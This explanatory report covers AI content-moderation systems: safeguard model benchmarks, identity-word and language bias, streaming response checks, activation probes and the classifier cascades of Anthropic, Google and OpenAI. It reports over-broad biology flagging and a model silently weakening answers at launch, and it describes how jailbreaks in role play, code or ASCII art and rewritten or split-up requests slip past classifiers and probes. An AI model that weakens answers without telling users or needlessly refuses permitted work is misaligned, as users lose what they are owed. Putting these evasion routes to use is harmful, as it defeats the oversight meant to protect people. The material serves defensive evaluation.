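OpenAI's hardest test gave each model several of the company's own policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. Small error rates add up quickly under this rule, so a model can score low even if it is usually right under each policy. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time under each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right for only 48% of items.

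OpenAI also reports F1 scores on two public test sets. F1 combines precision P and detection rate D into one number:

F1 = 2 × P × D / (P + D)

An F1 score is high only if detection and precision are both high. A check with 95% detection and 99% precision has an F1 of 97%. If precision falls to 9%, as it can when violations are rare, F1 falls to about 16%. The score therefore depends on the mix of items in the test, and is a poor guide to the check's performance on a company's traffic unless the mix there is similar.

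One set is a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. The other, ToxicChat, contains questions that people asked an open-source chatbot.

| Model | All labels correct | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
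| gpt-oss, larger, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training helped most when the models applied several policies at once, raising the larger model's result by almost 14 points. It added only two or three points on the public datasets, and GPT-5-thinking still did better on ToxicChat. The smaller safeguard model did about as well as the larger one on both public datasets, so many companies may have little reason to pay for the larger one.

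OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company with a stable rule and plenty of data may do better to train one. It also says that running the model on everything would be slow and take a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches.

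### Whether more reasoning helps

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at three levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, it averaged an F1 of 90.5% over six test sets and took about 8 seconds per item. At medium effort, it scored 90.0% and took 22 seconds, and at high effort it scored 82.0% and took 63 seconds. An operator who increases reasoning effort could therefore make a check both slower and worse.

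The same researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, built a smaller policy-reading model called AdaGuard. It receives a prompt and a list of policies, estimates how hard each policy is to apply to that prompt, and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. Training gave the largest reward when reasoning corrected a verdict that would otherwise have been wrong, and the largest penalty when it made a correct one wrong. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and made about 17% wrong, a fairly small net gain.

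AdaGuard averaged an F1 score of 90.3% with automatic selection of when to reason, and took about 7.5 seconds per item. It scored 89.3% in 2.6 seconds with reasoning switched off. The one-point gain does not justify almost tripling the delay while a user is waiting, though the written reasons could still help someone who reviews the decision later.

Policy-reading models had a clearer advantage on policies that were not in AdaGuard's training data. AdaGuard scored 88.2% on these and gpt-oss-safeguard 86.7% at its best setting, while three guard models with fixed categories scored between 71% and 78%. Gemma-4-26B, a larger general model with no special training in moderation, scored 88.8%. Kazemi Rad and colleagues produced the test policies with the same automated process as the training data, so real company policies may be harder.

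### Specialised systems and general models

A company can also ask an ordinary language model whether an item is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares this approach with specialised systems trained to detect harmful content or attacks. The researchers tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. None of the three sells a specialised system.

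Their first set had 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. The second had 1,300 pairs of prompts and responses and left out hate speech. The best specialised and general systems detected between 93% and 96% of harmful items, with no significant difference between the two types. On prompts, the specialised Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, while the general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones.

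They differed more clearly in speed, with the typical specialised system about five times faster than the typical general model. Qwen3Guard checked a response in 0.13 seconds and GPT-5.2 in 1.12 seconds. GPT-5.2 also cost $0.95 per 1,000 responses, or $950 a day for an application with a million daily exchanges. Qwen3Guard would cost $86 a day processing responses one at a time, or about $11 in batches. But Waibl and colleagues found that cost depended more on how an operator ran a model than on its type, and gpt-oss-120b was cheap too.

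The order changed for jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request, for instance as role play or in code. The researchers put harmless requests into the same disguises to find out what the systems were reacting to. The median specialised detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of them, and the median general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the attacks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests.

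Many specialised detectors apparently react to the disguise rather than the request inside it. That may be tolerable for text in an odd code, which few ordinary users send, but blocking half of users' role play would be unacceptable in a storytelling app. When the researchers drew the request in large letters made of keyboard characters, the median system detected only 11.6% of attacks.

Specialised detectors were still better at spotting prompt injection. PIGuard found 92.1% of these attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model found more than 69.2%. The comparison was a little unfair to the general models, because they were instructed to look for harm, with no mention of injection.

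### What clear-cut test items leave out

BELLS-O contains only prompts that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so it has no borderline cases like the message to the sister's ex. This makes its labels reliable, but a system could get every borderline case wrong and still rank first.

Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 1% on equally easy prompts. When violations are rare, even that rate would produce far more wrongful flags than correct ones.

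The same model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, did far worse on harder material. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested it on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. It flagged 26.2% of the English sentences as unsafe. BELLS-O also counted the model's milder label, "controversial", as a flag, so this test was more lenient in that respect. But Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and the sentences came from a test suite designed to expose mistakes.

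Real traffic lies somewhere between these two tests. If 2% of an application's 999,000 acceptable exchanges a day were as confusing as those sentences, the model would wrongly flag about 5,200 of them. BELLS-O used no traffic from live services, so its results can't be used to estimate the true share.

Artificial test items can also distort results when the model being tested is related to the one that generated them. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their prompts with a Mistral model, and at first a small Mistral model scored well above the other systems, with 97% detection. They suspected that it was detecting statistical traces of the related model's writing. After they had other models paraphrase the generated prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

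### Words that name a group

Many of the hardest cases involve speech about minority groups, because an insult and a reply to it often share the same words. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation APIs between March and August 2024. The table gives the APIs' error rates on two collections of text. The first contains short posts, many of them openly hateful, and the second focuses on implied insults and stereotypes.

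| API | Open: harmless flagged | Open: hate missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

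OpenAI's API missed few open insults but over half of the implied ones. The labels in such collections are disputable. When the researchers reread a sample of the supposed misses, they judged 7% to 12% of them, depending on the API, not to be hateful. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but not low enough to change the pattern.

The researchers swapped one identity word for another in otherwise identical sentences to isolate the effect of naming a group. Sentences with words for gay people scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences with words for the majority group. A harmless sentence that scored 0.30 about straight people would thus score 0.54 about gay people, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Scores for Latino and Asian people showed little bias, and OpenAI's API was the least biased overall.

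Hartmann and colleagues found that automated checks flagged people who described their own lives or answered an insult, and missed insults that avoided naming the targeted group. The training data is a likely explanation for both errors. In one of the test collections, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on data like that would learn to treat the words themselves as a warning sign.

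Badly chosen thresholds caused some of the mistakes. On a collection of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Yet it scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. This measure, called AUC, does not depend on a threshold, and chance would give 50%. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, with some extra false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

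Dialect can mislead both classifiers and the people who label their training examples. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A classifier trained on labels made without that information would have reproduced the labellers' mistakes.

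OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 selected artificial examples to an earlier classifier's training data somewhat reduced its bias. The examples also raised its average precision on hateful content, measured across all thresholds, from 0.417 to 0.551. The OpenAI model that Hartmann and colleagues tested is out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a successor that the company described as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. It would take a new audit to determine whether the successor still reacts to identity words.

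### Weaker languages

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes moderation software, tested five freely available systems in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and hateful ones without slurs or swearing. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 8.6% of the hateful sentences in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. With about 140 hateful sentences per language, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

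The model flagged few Hindi sentences of any kind, so its false-positive rate was lower for Hindi than for any other language, at 19.9% of harmless sentences. That rate alone would have hidden the problem, because it might suggest that Hindi speakers were treated best.

Larger models did not close the gap. Averaged over the nine other languages, AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Native speakers who had labelled the same sentences scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure of accuracy, so people could judge these sentences fairly reliably.

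Policy-reading models also do worse outside English, and the language of the policy matters as well as that of the conversation. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started from questions written by doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. They had language models turn these into policies and conversations, then translated both into ten African languages. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97.3% when the policy and conversation were both in English. Its F1 fell to 84.9% when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78.3% when the policy was too. The larger version fell from 95.1% to 81.5% and then to 52.0%.

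A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard therefore has a reason to keep its policy in English even when its users write in Yoruba or Zulu. But part of the drop may come from poor translation. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate, and although they discarded the worst results, native speakers checked only a small sample in four of the languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 chat model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured how well the models refuse harmful requests, whereas automated checks classify them, but the result is still a good reason to test each system in each language instead of assuming which languages are safest.

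Collecting labelled examples in every language would be very expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper method that groups 100 languages by similarity, trains a classifier on examples translated into 13 of them, and relies on what it learns carrying over to the other 87. Training may not make a classifier reliable even in the languages it covers. PolyGuard, another guard model in the 11-language test, was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, but its AUC was only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi typed in Latin letters.

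## Screening a response while it is being produced

Once the model starts writing, the company can check the response itself instead of predicting it from the prompt. It has to check quickly, because chatbots usually display each token (a word or part of a word) as they generate it. The company has to decide how much text a user may see before a check finishes.

### Three ways to time the check

A company can hold back the whole response until a classifier has scored it. This is the safest arrangement because the user sees nothing of a response that the classifier flags. The scoring may take very little time. In the BELLS-O tests, Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per response. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the model to finish writing.

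The application can instead release the response in pieces. It collects a few dozen tokens, checks them together with everything before them, and displays them if they pass. It can also display each token as soon as it is generated while a check runs alongside, and stop or withdraw the response if the check finds a violation.

Suppose a model writes 40 tokens a second and produces a response of 800 tokens, or about 600 words. The application checks the response in pieces of 40 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The response begins to break a rule partway through, at the start of a new piece. The table shows how long the user waits for the first text and how many violating tokens appear on the screen. The last column assumes that the classifier needs three pieces to recognise the violation.

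| Arrangement | Wait for first text | Shown if one piece is enough | Shown if it takes three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the whole response | 20.2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Check each piece, then release it | 1.2 seconds | 0 | 80 |
| Show at once, check alongside | almost none | 48 | 128 |

Checking the response in pieces removes most of the delay, and users see no violating text if the classifier recognises the violation immediately. Checking the text while it is displayed saves only about another second here, but it is more useful when the check is slow. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard took about 8 seconds per item at its lowest reasoning effort. Few users would accept that pause, but if the application shows the text in the meantime, they will have seen 360 violating tokens, or about 270 words, before the check finishes. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal Safety Reasoner while the response is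 displayed and can still intervene if it detects unsafe content.

In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer using Microsoft's Azure service found that responses stalled after the first piece of text. Another user suspected Azure's content filter, which by default buffers text and checks it before release. When the developer set the filter to run while text was being displayed, the application started responding at "lightning speed".

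Withdrawing text works best for users who did not want it, such as someone who asked for a ghost story and got a graphic description of mutilation. A user seeking forbidden instructions can copy them before they disappear. Withdrawal is even less effective when the text goes to another company's application. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* guide tells developers to discard the partial output when a classifier stops a response, but Anthropic cannot delete what their software has already received.

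Images and video are easier to hold back, because users expect to wait for a finished result. Safety Reasoner evaluates the output of OpenAI's image generator and Sora 2 step by step and can block it in real time.

However the screening is arranged, the system must reliably stop the output when a classifier flags it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's first streaming system in which the classifier flagged the harmful content produced by one attack, but a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. As a result, the attack seemed to have defeated the classifiers. A company that tests only its classifier's accuracy would miss a fault like this.

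### Why half a response is hard to judge

A model writing a crime story might produce the sentence "The inspector opened the dead man's notebook and read out the recipe." The recipe that follows could be for plum cake or for poison. The sentence is harmless in either case, so a good check lets it through and intervenes only if a recipe for poison appears.

Many moderation classifiers are trained only on complete texts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that some tools apply these classifiers to an unfinished response as if it were complete. A classifier used this way may misclassify a sentence whose meaning depends on what follows.

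Training a classifier on fragments raises a different problem, because labels usually apply to whole responses. Suppose half of the stories that open with the notebook continue with cake and half with poison. If every fragment is given the label of its story, the shared opening is labelled harmful half the time, and training pushes its score towards 50%. A threshold just below 50% would then stop all the stories, including the harmless ones.

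One solution is to label individual tokens in the response, so that a classifier can learn where the harm begins. *From Judgment to Interference* introduces a collection of 29,000 prompt-response pairs labeled this way. Such labels take more work to produce than a single label for each response.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, keeps the whole-response labels but changes training so that errors count most where the classifier's harm score is highest. The classifier can therefore score the notebook sentence as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the poison appears. Training heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless story, because in use a single flag would cut off the rest of the story.

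A classifier can also predict whether a response will become harmful. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, StreamGuard, to score a partial response by the expected harmfulness of its likely continuations. They estimate this for training by having a model continue the partial response several times. If three of ten continuations turned harmful, for example, the target score might be 0.3. StreamGuard reached an F1 of 81.9% on partial responses, compared with 80.4% for a streaming version of Qwen3Guard of the same size.

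That is a small gain, and although forecasting can stop a response before any harm appears, it will also stop some responses that would have turned out fine. The earlier stop may be justified for instructions on making a weapon, but probably not for fiction.

### A cheap check inside the model

Running a second language model over every response is expensive. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. A linear probe is a much cheaper classifier that reuses work the model has already done. To choose each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

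score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean that harm is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. However, only a company with access to the model's activations can use a probe. An application that calls another company's model through an API normally receives only the text.

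A check that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a probe gives a harmless token a very high score once in every 100,000 tokens. If one high score were enough to stop a response, the application would cut off about 0.8% of harmless 800-token responses, or 8,000 in every million.

Averaging the scores prevents most of these errors. If a window of 16 tokens has 15 ordinary tokens that score −4 and one odd token that scores +6, the average is −3.4, far below a threshold of 0, so the response continues. A harmful passage has many high-scoring tokens in a row. If each scores +2, the average rises above 0 once 11 of the 16 tokens belong to that passage. Averaging therefore delays the flag by ten tokens, or roughly seven or eight words.

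Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens. Much shorter windows let odd tokens through, and much longer ones also made the probe less accurate, presumably because they dilute a short harmful passage. In use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of dilution. The Google DeepMind researchers tested probes on prompts to Gemini models, some close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over the entire prompt missed 99.1% of the cyberattack requests in these long prompts. Using the highest point of a running average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, because a false peak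 can occur in many places across a million tokens. A more elaborate probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any 10 tokens, missed 3.0% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

### Anthropic's cascade, step by step

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on all traffic, and a more accurate check on whatever the first one flags. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a flag only triggers the second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic built to guard against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

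A probe scores every exchange while Claude generates the response. The system sends the exchange to another classifier only if the running average of the probe's scores rises above a threshold. This classifier is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this task. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, and refuses the request if the result is too high.

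For example, a chemistry student's question might get +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, which is below a threshold of 0, so the student gets an answer. (These scores and the threshold are invented.) Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a good reason not to let it refuse anything alone. They kept its score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The combination stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than two separate classifiers together.

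In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the second stage would examine about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, some of which may be real attacks.

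The system used about a fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's baseline, a single classifier that examined every exchange. In an intermediate version, the first stage was a language model that needed a third as much computation as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of computation, the intermediate version takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Replacing its first stage with a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The rest of the saving came from the intermediate version itself, newer models and better engineering.

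| Anthropic system | Relative cost | Serious failures / test queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

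Cunningham and colleagues overstate the cascade's contribution when they contrast the 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The 0.38% was an increase of 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and that system used different rules. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the new comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe therefore mainly lowered cost, and most of the reduction in wrongful refusals came from earlier changes.

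Even so, the technology has improved a lot since the first prototype. The version that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers would have refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a public product.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

Anthropic's 2025 system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. The response classifier did not have the prompt, so the system could miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. An exchange classifier first scores the prompt, then scores the response in batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context.

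To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The exchange classifier had 0.00885 serious failures per thousand test queries, about half the older design's 0.01871.

However, the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much, because the earlier research found that the classifiers account for most of a system's resistance. The small number of failures is a bigger problem, since chance alone would produce a split of 13 to 2 or better about a quarter of the time if both systems had the same underlying failure rate.

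Four of the attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. With this further evidence, it seems likely that reading both parts of the exchange together helps, but the measured size of the gain is uncertain.

The final cascade had the lowest failure rate, with one serious failure in about 1,700 hours of testing, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The comparison with the first two systems is inexact because Anthropic had by then changed some of the questions and raised the rewards. Paid testing of this kind can show that attacks are hard to find, but not that none exist. Experts working outside the reward programme found attacks that worked generally against the two-stage cascade without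 a probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini has two thresholds. If the probe's score falls below the lower one, the prompt passes. If it rises above the upper one, the system classifies the prompt as an attack. Only prompts between the thresholds go to a language model, which makes the final decision. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange alone but needs the second stage to refuse one. The cascade tested for Gemini also saves money on obvious attacks by skipping the language model, but if a harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold, no later check corrects the mistake.

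With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade sent it about 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

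This work led Google to deploy probes in Gemini, but the published tests cover only prompts about cyberattacks. They do not measure whether a probe could flag a response partway through. The results therefore support cascades in general more than they support streaming checks.

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses a small, fast classifier to find content on the subject, whether harmful or not, and then has Safety Reasoner examine it. OpenAI tunes the classifier to miss as little as possible. A biology student's homework may well reach Safety Reasoner, which places the model's output in a detailed set of categories to determine how best to respond. Sorting by topic makes the classifier's task easier, because recognising biology is simpler than recognising a disguised attack, but it sends a lot of innocent material to an expensive model.

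That helps explain why safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. Another reason is that OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and a lot of computing power for checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the actual risks. OpenAI doesn't give an average for the share of computing power used.

All cascades depend on the first stage to flag anything suspicious. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested lightweight classifiers that score a prompt by its words and letter sequences. On familiar kinds of attack, the best of them matched models that need much more compute. On attacks from collections that were not in the training data, they confidently classified 72% as harmless. Those attacks never reach the second stage, so making it more accurate doesn't help.

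Probes use richer information than word counts, but disguised attacks can still get past them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look like ordinary requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. An operator can reduce the risk by sending a random sample of cleared traffic to the second stage, which would at least show how much the first stage misses.

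### What the application does after a flag

The simplest way to handle a flag is to block the request before the user sees any output. If the response has already begun, the application can stop it midway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains what developers must do in this case. The stream ends with a marker that gives "refusal" as the reason, but the request still counts as successful, so software that looks only for errors will miss the refusal. The developer must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the material stays in the context and the classifier keeps refusing.

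The checks can flag material that did not come from the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. An ordinary request to summarize a security report might trigger a flag because of what the report contains.

A less drastic option is to add instructions that steer the model towards a safe answer, as Anthropic does when a classifier suspects malware. The application can also hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. It sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and notified users each time. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions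 on average.

Handing over means a false alarm does less harm, because the user still gets an answer. A company can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging than it could if every flag meant a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately flag requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic had retrained the classifier by August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in testing, so many of the original switches had evidently been unnecessary.

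The weaker model may take over in the middle of an answer. If the application streams the response, the text already shown stays in place and the weaker model continues from it. If it does not stream, the system discards the partial answer and the weaker model answers from the beginning. The second method is cleaner because the user sees nothing the stronger model wrote before the flag. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no substitute answer, because Anthropic blocks them outright.

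An application can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 did this at launch for requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document, and researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic then said it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The objection was sound, because users who don't know that a check intervened may rely on the weakened answer instead of rephrasing the request, using another tool or reporting a mistake. Hiding the intervention does make it harder for an attacker to find out what triggers the classifier, but it harms every user who is wrongly flagged.

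### Harm that no single exchange reveals

The main weakness of real-time screening is that it assesses each exchange largely on its own, with at most the current conversation as context. Someone could split a harmful project into requests that each look like ordinary work, and even a very accurate classifier might not flag any of them.

After a conversation switches to a weaker model, Anthropic's API can send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This doesn't carry over to new conversations, so a user who opens one starts again with the stronger model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic, partly to defend against attacks that "operate across many requests", which a company can reconstruct only by auditing past exchanges.

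## What two blocking layers catch together, and what both miss

A company that runs both pre-moderation and real-time screening expects the screening to catch much of what pre-moderation misses. Using both is justified if each layer misses some violations, the two layers miss different ones, and stopping the extra violations is worth blocking additional acceptable requests.

Each layer misses some violations. Even the best systems that Waibl and colleagues tested missed 4% to 7% of plainly harmful items. The two layers plausibly miss different violations, because real-time screening can check the response and pre-moderation can use the account's history. But checks that use different evidence can still fail on the same items, and how much the two layers catch together depends heavily on how often that happens.

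### Calculating the joint miss rate

The application in the earlier example handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 break a rule. Suppose pre-moderation catches 60% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable requests, while real-time screening catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.1%. Pre-moderation alone would miss 400 violations a day, and real-time screening alone would miss 200.

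If the two layers' misses are independent, real-time screening is as likely to catch a violation that got past pre-moderation as any other. It then misses 20% of the 400 that got past, so 80 violations reach users.

If real-time screening instead misses 40% of the 400 violations that pre-moderation missed, 160 get through, twice as many as before, although neither layer's own detection rate has changed. Real-time screening still misses only 20% of all violations because it misses just 40 of the other 600. Its better detection on those 600 doesn't help users, because pre-moderation has already blocked them.

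The general formula is:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + c

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and c is the covariance of their misses, which measures how much more often the layers miss the same item than they would if their misses were independent. In the example, m₁m₂ = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and c is also 0.08, so the joint miss rate is 0.16. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so at worst 200 violations get through and pre-moderation adds nothing. At best, the covariance is negative and each layer catches everything the other misses.

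Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the covariance in terms of the correlation r between the misses, which is easier to compare across systems:

c = r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

An r of 0 means independence. The example with 160 violations has an r of about 0.41.

A company that measures real-time screening only in its live product may misread the result. With the overlap, 400 violations reach that layer and it catches 240 of them, or 60%, compared with 80% in testing. The rate is lower because pre-moderation has already removed many of the easy cases, not because the classifier has deteriorated.

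To measure the overlap, the company has to run both layers on the same labelled violations. This means generating responses in a test environment even to prompts that pre-moderation would have blocked. With 1,000 labelled violations, the company could easily distinguish a joint miss rate of 8% from one of 16%, but with 25 the difference would be only 2 misses versus 4, too few to distinguish the rates reliably.

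### Either layer may block, or both must agree

When either layer can block an exchange, wrongful blocks add up. Pre-moderation wrongly blocks 4,995 acceptable requests a day. If the two layers' false alarms are independent, real-time screening blocks another 994 of the acceptable requests that remain. The total is about 6,000 whether or not both layers miss the same exchanges.

The company could instead require both layers to flag an exchange before blocking it. A strict cascade works this way, since a flag from the first check, which uses less compute, only sends the item to a more accurate one. The table compares the two rules, assuming for both that the layers' false alarms are independent.

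| Arrangement | Violations stopped | Violations let through | Acceptable requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-moderation alone | 600 | 400 | 4,995 |
| Real-time screening alone | 800 | 200 | 999 |
| Either may block, independent misses | 920 | 80 | 5,989 |
| Either may block, overlapping misses | 840 | 160 | 5,989 |
| Both must agree, independent misses | 480 | 520 | 5 |
| Both must agree, overlapping misses | 560 | 440 | 5 |

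Requiring both layers to agree before blocking nearly eliminates wrongful blocks, but it stops fewer violations than either layer alone. It stops more violations when the layers' misses overlap, because layers that miss the same violations also catch the same ones. Overlapping false alarms increase wrongful blocks. If real-time screening also flagged a tenth of the acceptable requests that pre-moderation wrongly flags, wrongful blocks would rise from 5 to about 500.

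A strict cascade can't catch more than its first check flags, so its operator sets a low threshold for that check. Suppose the low threshold makes pre-moderation flag 98% of violations and 5% of acceptable requests. If the two checks' errors are independent, the cascade would stop 784 violations and wrongly block about 50 requests. Real-time screening alone stops 800 violations but wrongly blocks about 20 times as many requests.

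### Whether the extra blocks are worth it

The fair way to judge a layer is by what it adds to the checks already in place. If the company already has real-time screening, adding pre-moderation as a second layer that may block requests leads to 4,990 more wrongful blocks a day. If the two layers' misses are independent, the second layer stops 120 more violations, or one for about every 42 additional wrongful blocks. If their misses overlap, it stops only 40 more, or one for about every 125.

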